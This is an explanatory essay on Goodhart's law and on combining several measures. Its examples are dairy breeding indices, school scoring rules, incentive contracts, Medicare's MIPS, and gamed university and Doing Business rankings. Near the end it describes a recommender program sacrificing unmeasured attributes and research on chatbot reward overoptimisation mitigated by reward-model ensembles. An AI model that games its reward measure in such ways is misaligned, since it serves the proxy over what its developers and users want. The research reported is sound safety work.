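Stopping the decline in fertility reduces progress in milk by only 8%, while improving both traits equally reduces it by 45%. When the index weights milk and fertility 4 to 1, fertility still gets worse, because its weight is too small to offset the effect of selecting for milk.

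The US Department of Agriculture published its first index in 1971, using only milk and fat. Its main index since 1994, Net Merit, estimates how much profit a bull's or cow's genes will add over an average daughter's lifetime. The report gives each trait's share of the total weight:

| Year | Milk, fat and protein | Length of productive life | Fertility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
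| 1994 | 74% | 20% | 0% |
| 2003 | 55% | 11% | 7% |
| 2010 | 35% | 22% | 11% |
| 2025 | 39% | 12% | 7% |

The rest went to traits such as udder health, body size, ease of calving and, from 2021, efficient use of feed. At the 2025 values, a pound of fat is worth $5.01 and a month of productive life $30. If one bull's daughters give 20 pounds more fat per lactation than another's but leave the herd four months sooner, the first bull gains about $100 on the index for fat and loses $120 for productive life.

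The 2003 revision of the index, which added fertility and ease of calving, raised farmers' profits less than the lost fertility might suggest. In *Selection on Net Merit to Improve Lifetime Profit*, VanRaden (2004) expected it to increase progress by 2%, worth $5 million a year nationally.

### What happened to fertility

Genetic merit for fertility stopped falling and then improved. García-Ruiz, Cole and colleagues (2016) report in *Changes in genetic selection differentials and generation intervals* that, after breeders adopted DNA testing, the genetic trend in daughter pregnancy rate, a measure of how quickly a bull's daughters conceive, went from close to zero to "large and favorable". Productive life and udder health improved in the same way.

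The index was probably responsible for much of the direction of this change, because better testing alone would not have given breeders a reason to choose fertile animals. Giving weight to productive life also helped indirectly, since farmers tend to cull cows that fail to conceive. But no group of Holsteins was bred with the new tests under the old milk-only index, so nobody can measure the index's share exactly. The remedy also came slowly, as fertility had been declining since the 1960s and the United States had no genetic evaluation of it until 2003. Groen Kennisnet's *Negative effects of animal breeding* (2024), part of a Dutch textbook, explains that breeders usually notice such side effects late because it takes time to tell a lasting trend from coincidence.

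Better management also affects cows' fertility, so farm fertility records are an unreliable guide to genetic change. Many farms now use hormones to control when cows come into heat, so a cow's record depends partly on the farm's schedule. According to University of Wisconsin–Madison Extension's *Cow fertility in the post genomic era*, genes account for only about 4% of the variation in daughter pregnancy rate and 1 to 2% of the variation in conception rates. The genetic trends that García-Ruiz and colleagues report are more informative because the calculations behind them are meant to remove the effects of management.

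A trait can get worse even when it is included in the index. USDA forecasts that selection on the 2025 version of Net Merit will lower daughter pregnancy rate by 0.2 points per decade, a delay of less than one day. The earlier decline was about 7.5 days per decade, so the index has nearly stopped it, as the weights of 2.5 to 1 did in the example. Conception rates should rise by about two points per decade. The score for feet and legs should get slightly worse, even though the index rewards a better one. USDA also publishes an index for farms that graze their cows and need them to calve in season. It gives fertility more weight, and daughter pregnancy rate should rise slightly under it.

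### Selecting faster

Before 2009, breeders judged a young bull mainly by its daughters, so they had to wait for the daughters to grow up, calve and give milk. **Genomic selection** removes most of this wait. Geneticists take DNA from many animals with known records, estimate how much each of thousands of genetic markers raises or lowers a trait, and add up the effects of the markers a newborn calf carries. The first official American genomic evaluations came out in January 2009, according to *Genomic selection in United States dairy cattle*, and within a few years most matings used bulls that had no daughters' records.

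The prediction for a calf is less accurate than one based on daughters, but breeders more than make up for this by saving time. The yearly gain is

gain per year = i × accuracy × genetic standard deviation ÷ years per generation

Suppose daughters' records give an accuracy of 0.9 and take seven years, while a DNA test gives 0.75 and takes two and a half. At the same selection intensity, i, the DNA test more than doubles the yearly gain, from 0.13 to 0.30 genetic standard deviations per unit of i.

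The actual change was about this large. García-Ruiz and colleagues found that the average age of bulls' fathers when the bulls were born fell from about seven years to less than two and a half. The yearly genetic gain rose by 50 to 100% for milk, fat and protein, and to three or four times its previous rate for fertility, productive life and udder health. Cole, in *How genomics transformed intensive dairy genetic improvement*, says that the time between generations is now approaching its biological minimum.

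Ten years before genomic selection arrived, Rauw and colleagues warned that DNA methods would speed up the side effects of selecting for production, and suggested that selecting for more traits might prevent this. The dairy record supports that suggestion. Once the index included fertility and health, a faster cycle sped up their improvement, so the claim that faster feedback does more damage fails for these traits. The faster cycle may not explain all of the improvement, because genomic selection also let breeders judge hard-to-measure traits more accurately, and the index changed in 2010 and 2014.

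The first half of the forecast may still hold for poorly recorded traits. Misztal and Lourenco (2024), in *Potential negative effects of genomic selection*, argue that faster selection can speed up the decline of such traits while improving well-recorded ones. In *Positive and Negative Impacts of Genomic Selection*, they list informal industry reports of sows dying younger, beef cattle with worse feet and legs, and dairy cows with shorter teats and less heat tolerance. These reports are weak evidence because they do not show how common the problems are or whether genomic selection caused them.

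Misztal and Lourenco expect less trouble in dairy cattle than in pigs and chickens because cattle breeders collect about as many records of fertility as of production. Pig breeders collect about one fertility record for every 15 production records, and breeders of egg-laying hens about one for every 200. In their example of a pig population with 1,000 sows per generation, genomic selection improves growth by 0.65 standard deviations per generation but reduces the number of piglets born dead by only 0.02. The correlations between traits can also change. They cite a study of pigs in which the conflict between growth and reproduction grew stronger under genomic selection, so an index built on old correlations might allow a decline that its designers thought they had prevented.

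### Inbreeding

Net Merit does not include genetic diversity, which a faster cycle can reduce. If breeders choose the best few bulls in every generation, later animals become more closely related. Inbred animals tend to be less healthy and less fertile, and breeders then have less variation to select from.

VanRaden, in *Genomic Tools to Improve Progress and Preserve Variation for Future Generations*, reports that average inbreeding among Holstein cows, calculated from their family trees, was 4.6% in 2000, 5.6% in 2009 and 6.6% in 2015. The recent increase of 0.17 points a year was faster than in the decade before, but about the same as the 0.16 points a year between 1985 and 2000, long before genomic selection. DNA tests give more worrying figures. In *Inbreeding and runs of homozygosity before and after genomic selection*, average inbreeding among tested North American Holsteins rose from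 12% for those born in 2011 to 15% for those born in 2016. The two sets of figures come from different methods and different groups of animals, so the gap between them does not show that family trees missed that much inbreeding.

A much faster breeding cycle need not cause harm. Doublet, Croiseau and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of genomic selection on genetic diversity and genetic gain*, studied bulls of three French breeds. Yearly genetic gain rose by 50% in Montbéliardes, 71% in Normandes and 33% in Holsteins, while the time between generations fell by roughly half. Inbreeding accelerated significantly only in the Holsteins, the breed whose yearly gain rose least.

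The longer-run effects are less certain. *Is genomic selection able to maintain genetic gain in the future?*, from Wageningen University & Research, describes a simulation of 50 generations. Genomic selection for a single trait always gave the fastest gains at first, but choosing animals by their own performance could achieve more in the end. A broader index may help here too. *The long term effects of genomic selection*, also from Wageningen, reports that selecting for many traits spreads the pressure across the genome and limits the loss of variation. Ma and colleagues' findings in real Holsteins fit this. About 35% of the genetic markers they examined became noticeably more or less common in the first 20 years after 1964, when selection covered few traits, but only 10% did in the next 20.

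### How breeding differs from running a school or a firm

The biggest difference is that cows cannot game Net Merit, even when a trait such as fertility is added, whereas teachers may find a way to game a second test if an education ministry adds one. Breeding therefore provides evidence about the harm that comes from selection and competition for resources, but little about gaming by the people or programs being measured.

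The farmers who supply the records can still distort them, often without meaning to. Rauw and colleagues mention that farmers may treat their highest-yielding cows better, give them more chances to conceive and cull them less readily. This can hide part of the link between high yield and poor fertility.

Breeders also have unusually good information about side effects. They have records of each cow's milk, calvings, illnesses and death, and the same bull can have daughters on many farms, which helps geneticists separate the effect of his genes from that of the care his daughters receive. Few schools could estimate how much raising marks reduces pupils' curiosity. But Net Merit measures only what affects a farm's profit. USDA acknowledges that animal welfare may be a goal of society, but the index assigns it no monetary value, so it protects a cow's health only as far as illness costs the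 farmer money.

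## What a basket of measures can and cannot repair

Dairy breeders largely halted the decline in cows' fertility by adding fertility to a score that already covered milk. Anyone copying this approach has to decide which measures to include and how to combine them.

Suppose an education ministry scores schools out of 100 on reading, maths, writing and well-being. It could use a **weighted sum**, multiplying each score by a weight and adding up the results, as breeders do in Net Merit. It could set **minimum standards** that every score must reach. It could count only the **worst score**, or take the **product** of the scores, so that one score near zero makes the result very low. Or it could publish an **unranked dashboard**, with the four scores side by side and no overall rating.

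The choice can change which school ranks first. In the table, one school scores 80, 70, 60 and 30, and another scores 58 on every measure.

| Rule | Uneven school | Even school |
|---|---|---|
| Average (a weighted sum with equal weights) | 60 | 58 |
| At least 40 on every score | Fails | Passes |
| Worst score | 30 | 58 |
| Product (shown as its fourth root) | 56 | 58 |

The uneven school wins only on the average. On a dashboard, neither school wins.

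### Several readings of the same thing

The case for a basket is strongest when every measure is a noisy reading of the same goal. In the ministry's contest among reading schemes with bell-curve errors, a single trial of each scheme gave a correlation of 0.71 between measure and goal. If the ministry averages four trials with independent errors, the variance of the error falls to a quarter and the correlation rises to 0.89. The top-scoring of 100 schemes then brings a true gain of about 2.2 marks instead of 1.8. Even if the ministry can run only 400 trials in total, testing 100 schemes four times each is better than testing 400 schemes once each, which would bring a gain of about 2.1.

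Economists have a more general argument for extra measures. An employer who cannot see how hard someone works has to judge by results, which also depend on luck. According to the **informativeness principle**, which Holmström and Steven Shavell published separately in 1979, a further signal is valuable in a contract if and only if it reveals something about what the worker did that the results do not. The signal can be a second measure of effort or evidence about luck. If every salesperson in a region sold less this year, one person's poor sales are weaker evidence of laziness. Even a very noisy signal has some value, though it should count for less.

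The principle also rules some measures out. Suppose a homeowner can make a burglary less likely by fitting good locks, but the locks don't affect how much a burglar takes. The insurer should make the owner pay part of the loss after any burglary, for example the first £500, to give the owner a reason to fit the locks. It should cover the rest in full, because the size of the loss gives no further information about whether the owner fitted them.

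This result comes from a model in which the worker has only one task. With several tasks, an informative signal can do harm. Comparing colleagues filters out luck they share, but it also gives them a reason to stop helping each other, or to agree to all work less hard. Holmström also advises against fully removing the effect of oil prices from oil executives' pay, because that would distort their investment decisions.

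### Measuring more of what people want

A basket can also cover things that a single measure leaves out. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, points out that if reading and arithmetic each make up half of a school's score, science, art and physical education add nothing to it. Schools quickly make the easy gains in whatever the ministry already measures, so even a crude measure of the other subjects can be worth adding. The number of hours spent on art is a poor measure of what children learn there, but counting those hours gives a school a reason not to cancel the classes.

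The content recommender example shows how much difference each added measure makes. Its four attributes initially total 17, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The table shows what happens if the program maximises some of them equally and lets the others fall to zero.

| Attributes measured | Value of each | Total (G) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 3 | 5.8 | 17.3 |
| 4 | 5 | 20 |

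Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that measuring two attributes does less harm than measuring one, but the total still ends up below where it started, whichever pair is chosen. Measuring three raises the total by only 0.3 and sacrifices the fourth attribute completely. If that attribute is community well-being, few people would think the gain worth it. Only a basket of all four reaches the best total, and the designers would have to know that nothing was missing from it.

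In this example each addition helps because the loss from an omitted attribute is limited. Where it isn't, a basket that is nearly complete can be as bad as a single measure. Take the invented company that paid dividends out of its reserves, and suppose people also care about its wages. With d, w and r as the changes in dividends, wages and reserves, in millions of pounds, let the goal be

G = 3 − 2^(−d) − 2^(−w) − 2^(−r)

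Moving £10 million from the reserves to dividends still lowers the goal from 0 to about −1,022. If the managers instead maximise dividends and wages equally, putting £5 million into each, the goal falls to about −1,021. Adding wages to the measure barely helps, because nearly all the damage comes from taking money out of the reserves.

### One measure or none

Once the ministry has fixed its weights, the weighted total is a single number that a school can maximise like a reading score. The total still equals the goal plus a discrepancy, so it can fail in every way a single measure can. If maximising any imperfect measure eventually damaged the goal, maximising an imperfect weighted basket would too, and the first and third claims about Goodhart's law could not both be true. A weighted basket can still help by making the discrepancy smaller, as the averaged trials did, or by limiting what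 the optimiser can sacrifice.

A ministry that refuses to combine its scores faces the opposite objection. The financial economist Michael Jensen argued that it is logically impossible to maximise in more than one dimension, and that purposeful behaviour therefore requires a single objective. Suppose a head teacher can raise reading by five points by letting well-being fall by five. Separate scores give no basis for deciding whether to do so, and the head teacher can defend either decision afterwards by pointing to whichever score it favoured. *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, And The Corporate Objective Function* (Jensen, 2001) proposes that firms maximise their total market value, which in economic theory is best for society as long as there are no monopolies and no externalities (effects on outsiders, such as pollution).

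The logic is sound, but it rules out less than it may seem to. "Get the highest total you can while keeping well-being above 40" is a definite instruction, and so is "raise your lowest score". Of the five kinds of basket, only the dashboard leaves the choice open. That may be acceptable if the dashboard is meant to inform people and nobody's pay depends on it. One objective also may not be enough, since a company's market value can rise while its pollution makes the neighbours' air worse.

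In *What Do Multiple Objectives Really Mean for Performance?* (2020), however, Obloj and Sengul found that French manufacturers did better on a measure when they pursued it as an objective, but worse as they pursued more objectives alongside it. This held for most objectives, though not all. The finding is a good reason to keep a basket small, but it also counts against the idea that having several objectives amounts to having none, because pursuing one of several still helped.

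One drawback of using several measures is that few changes improve all of them. If a change is equally likely to help or hurt each measure, independently of the others, it has a 1 in 16 chance of improving all the measures in a basket of four and a 1 in 1,024 chance in a basket of ten. *Hoping for A to Z While Rewarding Only A* (Ethiraj and Levinthal, 2009) found in simulations that many weakly correlated measures can leave even a simple organisation stuck.

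A firm can reduce the drawbacks of pursuing several goals by dividing up the work to suit them. McCombs School of Business' *When Firms Pursue Multiple Goals, Organization Design Is Crucial* recommends keeping two goals together when one activity serves both, and assigning them to separate specialised units when they require different activities and skills.

### Stopping one score from swamping the rest

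People who maximise a weighted sum put their effort wherever it adds most to the total. Suppose a school has 12 spare hours a week, and an hour adds either 3 marks to its reading score or 2 to its speaking score. If the ministry adds up the two scores, the school will spend all 12 hours on reading, as if the ministry had never measured speaking. Changing the weights doesn't produce a balance either, because the school will switch all 12 hours to speaking once a mark in speaking counts for more than 1.5 marks in reading.

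The same difficulty arises with Holmström's salesperson, who divides the week between selling and building the firm's reputation. If the firm needs both, it must reward an hour of each equally, or the salesperson will favour one. But measures of reputation are noisy, and a large reward for a noisy measure makes the salesperson's pay depend heavily on luck. If the noise means that the firm should pay only a quarter of what an hour on reputation is worth, it must pay the same amount for an hour of selling, even though it can count sales perfectly. The salesperson then has a weaker incentive to do either.

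Other ways of combining the scores give a school a reason to work on both. The ministry could add up the square roots of the scores, so that each extra mark in a subject adds less to the total than the one before. The first 9 marks add 3 points, and the next 27 add 3 more. The table shows how the school would divide its 12 hours under each rule. For the last column, suppose the school discovers a drill that adds 10 marks an hour to the reading score but teaches the children nothing.

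| How the ministry combines the scores | Hours on speaking | Hours on speaking with the drill available |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of square roots | 4.8 | 2 |
| Sum, with at least 10 marks in speaking | 5 | 5 |
| Product | 6 | 6 |
| Worst score | 7.2 | 10 |

Under every rule except the plain sum, the school still teaches some speaking. Under the square-root rule, it moves time from speaking to the drill. When only the worst score counts, it drills for just two hours, because raising the reading score above the speaking score doesn't improve the result. But under every rule, the school now spends all its reading time on the drill, so a basket can limit the damage from a corrupted measure but can't repair it.

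Judging schools by their worst score has drawbacks too. The lowest of several scores is often the unluckiest one. If four tests measure the same thing with independent bell-curve errors, their average correlates with the goal at 0.89, but the lowest score correlates at only 0.82, about the same as the average of two tests. And if a school's lowest score is for well-being, because the town's main employer has closed, teaching better won't raise the school's rating.

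### New gaming at the thresholds

These rules also lose an advantage of fixed weights, which reward every extra mark equally. Holmström notes that a monthly bonus for passing a sales target gives people a reason to move sales from one period to another, as the software company's commission scheme did. Minimum standards create the same incentive in each component of a basket. A school that needs 10 marks in speaking has a strong reason to get the tenth by any means, but it gains nothing from an eleventh unless speaking also counts in the total.

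Manheim is more favourable to sales targets. He expects salespeople to be less likely to steal credit from colleagues or harass customers when they earn a bonus for reaching a set number than when they are rewarded for selling as much as possible. Both arguments are plausible because they concern different people. A target takes the pressure off salespeople who are well past it and concentrates it on those just short of it. Which effect is larger depends on how many people are near the target and how easily they can shift or falsify results.

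Manheim also warns that a limit can become a target. In an example he takes from Steven Shorrock, regulators capped the number of hours airline crews could be on duty. Airlines then had to record those hours, and they tried to schedule crews as close to the cap as possible. Some crews may have ended up more tired than before the rule, but Manheim gives no figures.

Multiplying scores together sets no threshold, but a false mark raises the product most when it is added to the weakest score. With scores of 20 and 60, five false marks on the lower score raise the product by 25%, while five on the higher score raise it by 8%. Auditors should therefore begin with recent improvements in the weakest scores.

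### Flaws that all the measures share

Averaging removes errors only if they are independent. Suppose half of the error variance in every test comes from a shared source, such as how well a class has practised multiple-choice technique. Averaging four tests then raises the correlation with the goal from 0.71 to 0.78, compared with 0.89 if the errors were independent. Even an unlimited number of tests would raise it only to 0.82, the same as two tests with independent errors.

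Adding similar measures does not prevent gaming either. Manheim points out that testing more subjects does nothing to stop pupils from cheating, and may make matters worse by taking up more lesson time and encouraging more teaching to the test. A teacher who alters answer sheets in maths can also alter them in science. A better addition would be a check that fails for different reasons, such as an inspector's visit.

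When the measures do have different weaknesses, how much this helps depends on how they are combined. Adding more measures can make a sum easier to game but a set of minimum standards harder to game. Suppose each of four measures independently has a one in five chance of having an easy trick for raising it. There is a 59% chance that at least one has a trick, and under a plain sum one is enough if the trick can raise the score without limit. If that measure has a weight of a quarter, a school can use the trick four times as much. If the worst score counts, a school can rely on tricks alone only if all four measures have one, and the chance of that is about 1 in 600.

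Manheim sees a similar trade-off in complexity. Measures that call for different behaviour are harder to game at the same time, but designers also find it harder to spot the gaming, and people trying to do a good job may no longer know what to aim for.

### Who sets the weights?

Breeders can base the weights in Net Merit on prices because their goal is farm profit. A child's well-being has no market price, so a ministry cannot set its weights the same way. It could check them only by comparing the weighted total with the goal, and if it could observe the goal, it wouldn't need the basket. In practice officials choose the weights, and people who want different results can argue for different weights indefinitely.

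Weights can also enter a total unnoticed. In an invented example, two towns teach native speakers and recent immigrants:

| | Town A | Town B |
|---|---|---|
| Native speakers' average | 70 | 72 |
| Immigrants' average | 50 | 54 |
| Share of pupils who are immigrants | 20% | 60% |
| Overall average | 66 | 61 |

Town B does better with both groups but has the lower overall average, because it teaches more of the children who find the test hard. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. Manheim cites an analysis of American education rankings in which comparing groups separately changed the order markedly. This is a good argument for publishing separate scores, but a parent choosing a school, or an official who has to close one, will still weigh the scores against each other, perhaps without noticing.

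The lack of correct weights is often not very serious. A school that beats another on all four scores ranks higher under any positive weights, and when scores tend to rise and fall together, most comparisons are nearly this clear. Weights matter when the scores disagree, which happens most among unusual cases that a strong optimiser is likely to find.

### Values that agree only in ordinary cases

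Scott Alexander develops this problem in *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018), using international surveys of happiness. Scandinavian countries come top when people rate their lives from 0 to 10. Latin American countries lead on positive emotion, African countries lead on how meaningful people find their lives, and Australia does very well on avoiding depression. All four are reasonable measures of happiness, and a healthy millionaire with a loving family would score higher on each than a prisoner in chronic pain. People learn the word from clear cases like these, which don't settle how much each ingredient should count. Two people could agree about happiness in 999 cases out of 1,000 without discovering that they mean slightly different things by it.

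Alexander thinks moral values behave in the same way, but diverge more sharply. Nearly every moral system approves of giving to charity and condemns stealing from the poor. At the extreme, though, maximising pleasure might mean filling the universe with rats on heroin, and following a religious ethic might mean spending all one's time singing hymns. Neither outcome would be second best by the standard of the other value. Alexander compares this to the San Francisco Bay Area's rail network, where several lines share a route as far as West Oakland and then run to opposite ends of the map. A passenger can easily follow both the Red Line and the Green Line as far as that station, but has no good way to follow both beyond it.

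For a basket, this means that weights which work well in ordinary cases may be useless when the values conflict. Suppose two values both rate the present at 10, and a drastic change would score 100 on one and −50 on the other. The change raises the sum from 20 to 50, so anyone maximising the sum would make it, although it is a disaster by one of the two values. A reader of Alexander's essay suggests a more cautious rule: scale the values so that they roughly agree in ordinary cases, then choose the option whose lowest score is highest. The lowest score is −50 for the change and 10 for the present, so this rule keeps the present. The reader argues that it at least guarantees nothing worse than ordinary life. But the guarantee covers only the values on the list, and adding one eccentric value could block almost any improvement.

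The goal itself may also not be well defined. Kaj_Sotala (2020), in *nostalgebraist*, opened a discussion of what the blogger nostalgebraist calls the recursive form of Goodhart's law. One participant, Abram Demski, explains that when people write down a "true goal" next to a measure, they have probably written down two measures, one better than the other. A charity that fights COVID-19, for example, could reduce official case numbers by making tests harder to get, so a donor might say that the real goal is fewer actual cases. Kaj_Sotala replies that fewer cases are also a means to an end, such as preventing deaths or helping society, and that anyone who follows the chain far enough is likely to reach something that is not well defined. There would then be no definite goal against which to check even a basket of every measure along the chain.

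Manheim thinks that some of these cases are not Goodhart's law at all. A child who wants everything in a sweet shop but has only one dollar will be upset whatever they buy, because their wishes conflict. No single measure or basket of measures could fix that. The same may be true of a committee whose members want incompatible things from a school.

A measure can still be useful without matching the goal perfectly, as long as the easiest way to raise it also serves the goal. Another participant once confessed to a professor that he passed exams by studying old papers instead of the subject. The professor answered that a good exam still allows cheating, but only cheating so intelligent that the cheat could have passed fairly. Another commenter adds that defining the range within which a measure is good enough takes work, but people can usually do it. People who stay within that range may never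 have to choose between measures that diverge outside it.

### Which rule for which basket?

Majka and El-Mhamdi describe how to combine several measures as an open question for research on Goodhart's law. They hope that suitable rules will make the combined measure more robust, partly because averaging reduces variance.

Lower variance helps with bell-curve errors but does little against rare, enormous ones. Suppose the ministry runs three trials of each of 10,000 schemes in its contest where one result in a thousand contains a typing error. If it averages the three results, about 30 schemes will have an error in at least one trial, and one of those schemes will almost certainly win. If it takes the middle result, a scheme benefits from errors only if two of its trials contain them. There is about a 3% chance that this happens to any of the 10,000 schemes, and the winner's expected true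 benefit rises from about zero with averaging to 3.7 marks.

The middle score works here because all three trials measure the same thing, so a result far from the others is probably wrong. It would be a bad rule for a bus company that scores 90 for passenger numbers, 85 for punctuality and 5 for safety, because the middle score of 85 would leave out the safety score, which matters most. In that case it is safer to use the worst score or set a minimum standard. A ministry with several reading tests and one well-being survey could take the middle reading score, then require both that score and the survey result to reach a minimum. This would protect against a typing error in one test and against schools neglecting well-being, but not against a trick that works on every reading test or the neglect of anything the ministry had forgotten to measure.

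## How baskets of measures have worked in practice

The best-known basket in business is the **balanced scorecard**, which the accounting scholar Robert Kaplan and the consultant David Norton introduced in 1992. They worried that managers who watched only financial results would neglect the work that next year's results depended on. Their scorecard adds measures of what customers think of the firm, how well its internal processes run, and how much it learns and innovates. Kaplan and Norton argued that managers who saw all these measures together could tell when one was improving at another's expense.

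Used like this, the scorecard is a dashboard. Once a firm bases bonuses on it, somebody has to decide how much each measure counts.

### A bank that let supervisors set the weights

In 2003 Christopher Ittner, David Larcker and Marshall Meyer described an international retail bank that let supervisors decide how much each measure counted. That decision can change which manager scores higher. In an invented example, one branch manager scores 80 on finance and 40 on everything else, while another scores 60 on finance and 70 on everything else. If finance counts for a quarter of the total, the second manager wins by 67.5 to 50. If a supervisor lets finance count for 80%, the first wins by 72 to 62.

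The bank's supervisors put the most weight on financial results. According to a summary by the accounting scholar James Martin, they also ignored some measures in the scorecard, considered factors outside it, and changed their criteria from one period to the next. They did not use this freedom to favour the non-financial measures that best predicted later profits. Branch managers complained of favouritism, and the bank eventually replaced the scorecard with a bonus formula based on revenue alone.

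The basket had therefore mostly reverted to a single measure before the bank abolished it. The study covers only one bank, so it cannot show how often this happens.

Broader evidence on scorecards is mixed. Ittner, Larcker and Randall (2003), in *Performance Implications of Strategic Performance Measurement in Financial Services Firms*, found that firms with a balanced scorecard process were more satisfied with how they measured performance, but that the process had almost no association with economic performance. They also found that firms using a wider range of measures than similar firms had higher stock market returns. Measuring more things may help even if a formal scorecard does not, or successful firms may have more money to spend on measurement.

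### Doctors who choose their own measures

Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme for older people, has scored doctors and other clinicians on a basket since 2017. Its Merit-based Incentive Payment System (MIPS) gives each clinician a total between 0 and 100, and raises or cuts their Medicare payments two years later. The largest cut was 4% at first and later rose to 9%. The total is a weighted sum of four categories:

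| Category | What clinicians reported | Weight in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of care | Six measures of their choice, from about 300 | 50% |
| Electronic records | 11 to 15 activities | 25% |
| Improving the practice | Usually four activities, from a list of 93 | 15% |
| Cost | Nothing, because Medicare used its own payment records | 10% |

*Moving beyond the Merit-based Incentive Payment System* (2018), a report by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, recommended abolishing the programme. One of its main objections was that clinicians would choose measures they expected to do well on, instead of trying to improve patients' health.

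Even a doctor who isn't trying to game the system gains from this choice. Suppose 20 measures apply to a doctor who is average on all of them, and each result contains an independent bell-curve error with a standard deviation of 1. The doctor's six best results will average about 1.1 too high. An equally good colleague in a field with only eight suitable measures will gain about 0.4, so the two doctors' totals are not comparable.

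Medicare calls a measure "topped out" when nearly everyone who reports it does well. Chung, Nicola and Rula reported in 2026 that 137 of the 275 measures they examined became topped out between 2017 and 2023. But for more than half of those 137, fewer than 5% of eligible doctors had reported the measure, so the high scores may only reflect doctors choosing to report what they were good at.

Some of the other components were easy to satisfy. In 2018, 40% of the total depended on activities that clinicians simply declared they had done, and some of these were basic standards of care. Clinicians in large health systems scored higher than independent ones, and Healthcare Dive reported that the gap was especially wide on measures that depend on technology, such as electronic prescribing.

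Amelia Bond and colleagues compared the 2019 scores of 80,246 primary care doctors with the care their patients received. The table gives some of their results.

| Result for patients | Doctors scoring 30 or less | Doctors scoring above 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Had a mammogram | 58.2% | 70.4% |
| Had a diabetic eye examination | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Had a flu vaccination | 78.0% | 76.8% |
| Emergency visits per 1,000 patients | 308 | 316 |
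| Hospital admissions per 1,000 patients | 255 | 225 |

High-scoring doctors' patients had more of some recommended tests and fewer hospital admissions than low-scoring doctors' patients, but the two groups did not differ significantly on four other outcomes. When Bond and colleagues combined the outcomes, 19% of the low scorers were among the best fifth of doctors, close to the 20% expected if scores had no relation to outcomes. Bond suggested to Medical Economics that the scores may depend more on keeping up with the programme's paperwork than on clinical performance.

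Similarly, Glance, Thirukumaran and colleagues (2021), in *Association Between the Physician Quality Score in the Merit-Based Incentive Payment System*, found no link between the quality scores of 38,830 clinicians and their hospitals' overall rates of complications after surgery. Among heart surgeons, however, low scores were associated with more deaths and readmissions after bypass operations. A hospital's results depend on many people, so the study could easily have missed differences between individual clinicians.

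These studies show that the basket measured quality poorly, but they provide little evidence of what strong pressure on it would do, because the pressure was weak. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Merit-Based Incentive Payment System*, followed 257,548 clinicians who took part every year from 2018 to 2022. More than 95% of them earned a bonus for 2018. The average reward stayed below $3,000 a year, while earlier research had estimated the cost of taking part at about $12,000 a year per doctor.

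In November 2026, CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, announced that it would end the traditional version of MIPS from 2031. Clinicians who stay in the programme must then use versions built around a specialty or a condition, which offer fewer measures to choose from. From 2027 they must also report at least one core measure for their specialty. This should make scores easier to compare, though clinicians will still choose some of their measures.

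England's basket of measures for general practices is a less discouraging example. Practices earn points, and therefore money, for their performance on a published set of indicators. *How does the quality of outcomes framework impact* describes the results of such schemes as mixed, but cites several studies in which recorded quality fell on many indicators after the payments for them stopped. The payments had therefore had some effect, although some of the fall may reflect changes in record-keeping rather than care.

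### False data and flawed design in two rankings

US News & World Report ranks universities by a weighted sum of measures. In the edition published in 2021, graduation and retention rates counted for 22%, reputation among other universities for 20%, spending per student for 10%, and class size for 8%. Columbia University came joint second.

In 2022 Michael Thaddeus, a mathematics professor at Columbia, challenged several figures that the university had supplied to US News. Columbia had reported that 82.5% of its undergraduate classes had fewer than 20 students, but later corrected the figure to 57.1%. US News withdrew Columbia's rank of 2nd and placed it 18th in the next edition. Columbia had not submitted data for that edition, so US News relied partly on other sources, and the fall does not show exactly how much the false figures had raised Columbia's rank.

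The false class-size figure affected only 8% of Columbia's score, but it would have decided the whole score in a ranking based on class size alone.

The ranking would have had other problems even if every figure had been true. A university could rise by spending more on each student, whether or not its students learnt more. Michael Bastedo and Nicholas Bowman found in 2010 that a university's published rank influenced what other universities later thought of it. The reputation score was therefore not fully independent of the ranking, and an error in one year's ranking could raise a university's reputation score in the next.

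The World Bank's Doing Business index ranked about 190 economies by how easy it was to run a company under their regulations. Each economy's overall score was a plain average of its scores in ten areas, such as starting a company, getting electricity and paying taxes. The Bank discontinued the index in 2021, after reviews found that someone had improperly altered data on China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan. Correcting the data moved China from 78th to 85th in the 2018 edition, and Azerbaijan from 34th to 28th in the 2020 edition.

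These errors were serious for an official index, but a larger weakness was that most of the unaffected figures described what the rules required of a standard, imaginary company in a country's largest city. In 2015 Mary Hallward-Driemeier and Lant Pritchett compared the figures with surveys of how long real firms had waited for permits and licences, and found almost no correlation. India rose from 142nd to 63rd between the 2015 and 2020 editions, based on figures from only Delhi and Mumbai. Its reforms may well have helped firms in those cities, but the rise is weak evidence about the rest of the country.

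The people who ran the index could also change a country's rank by changing the method. Justin Sandefur and Divyanshi Wadhwa calculated in 2018 that large swings in Chile's rank came mostly from new definitions and added components, and that its rank would have been fairly steady under a constant method. Even if they had no political motive, these changes made the index a poor guide to whether Chile's regulations were improving.

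### Five reward models instead of one

Developers of AI systems can test whether a basket of measures helps by training the same chatbot against one reward model or against an **ensemble**, a set of models that score the same thing. The same test isn't possible for Doing Business, because nobody can rerun it with a single component.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data, each with a different random starting point. As in the experiments of Gao and colleagues, a much larger reward model stood in for the goal. The researchers combined the five scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. An invented example shows how the choice can matter:

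| Five scores | Average | Average minus half the variance | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 9 | 3.4 | −0.5 | 2 |
| 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

One model greatly overrates the first answer, and the average still prefers it. The other two rules choose the second.

When the chatbot picked the best of up to 12,500 answers, all three rules prevented overoptimisation and improved final quality by about 30% compared with a single reward model. The researchers then mislabelled a quarter of the training comparisons to imitate disagreement among human judges. The two cautious rules still prevented overoptimisation, but averaging did not.

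Overoptimisation was harder to control with reinforcement learning. The cautious rules reduced it, but eliminating it also required a small penalty for drifting away from the original chatbot. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as large, which made the chatbot's answers noticeably worse.

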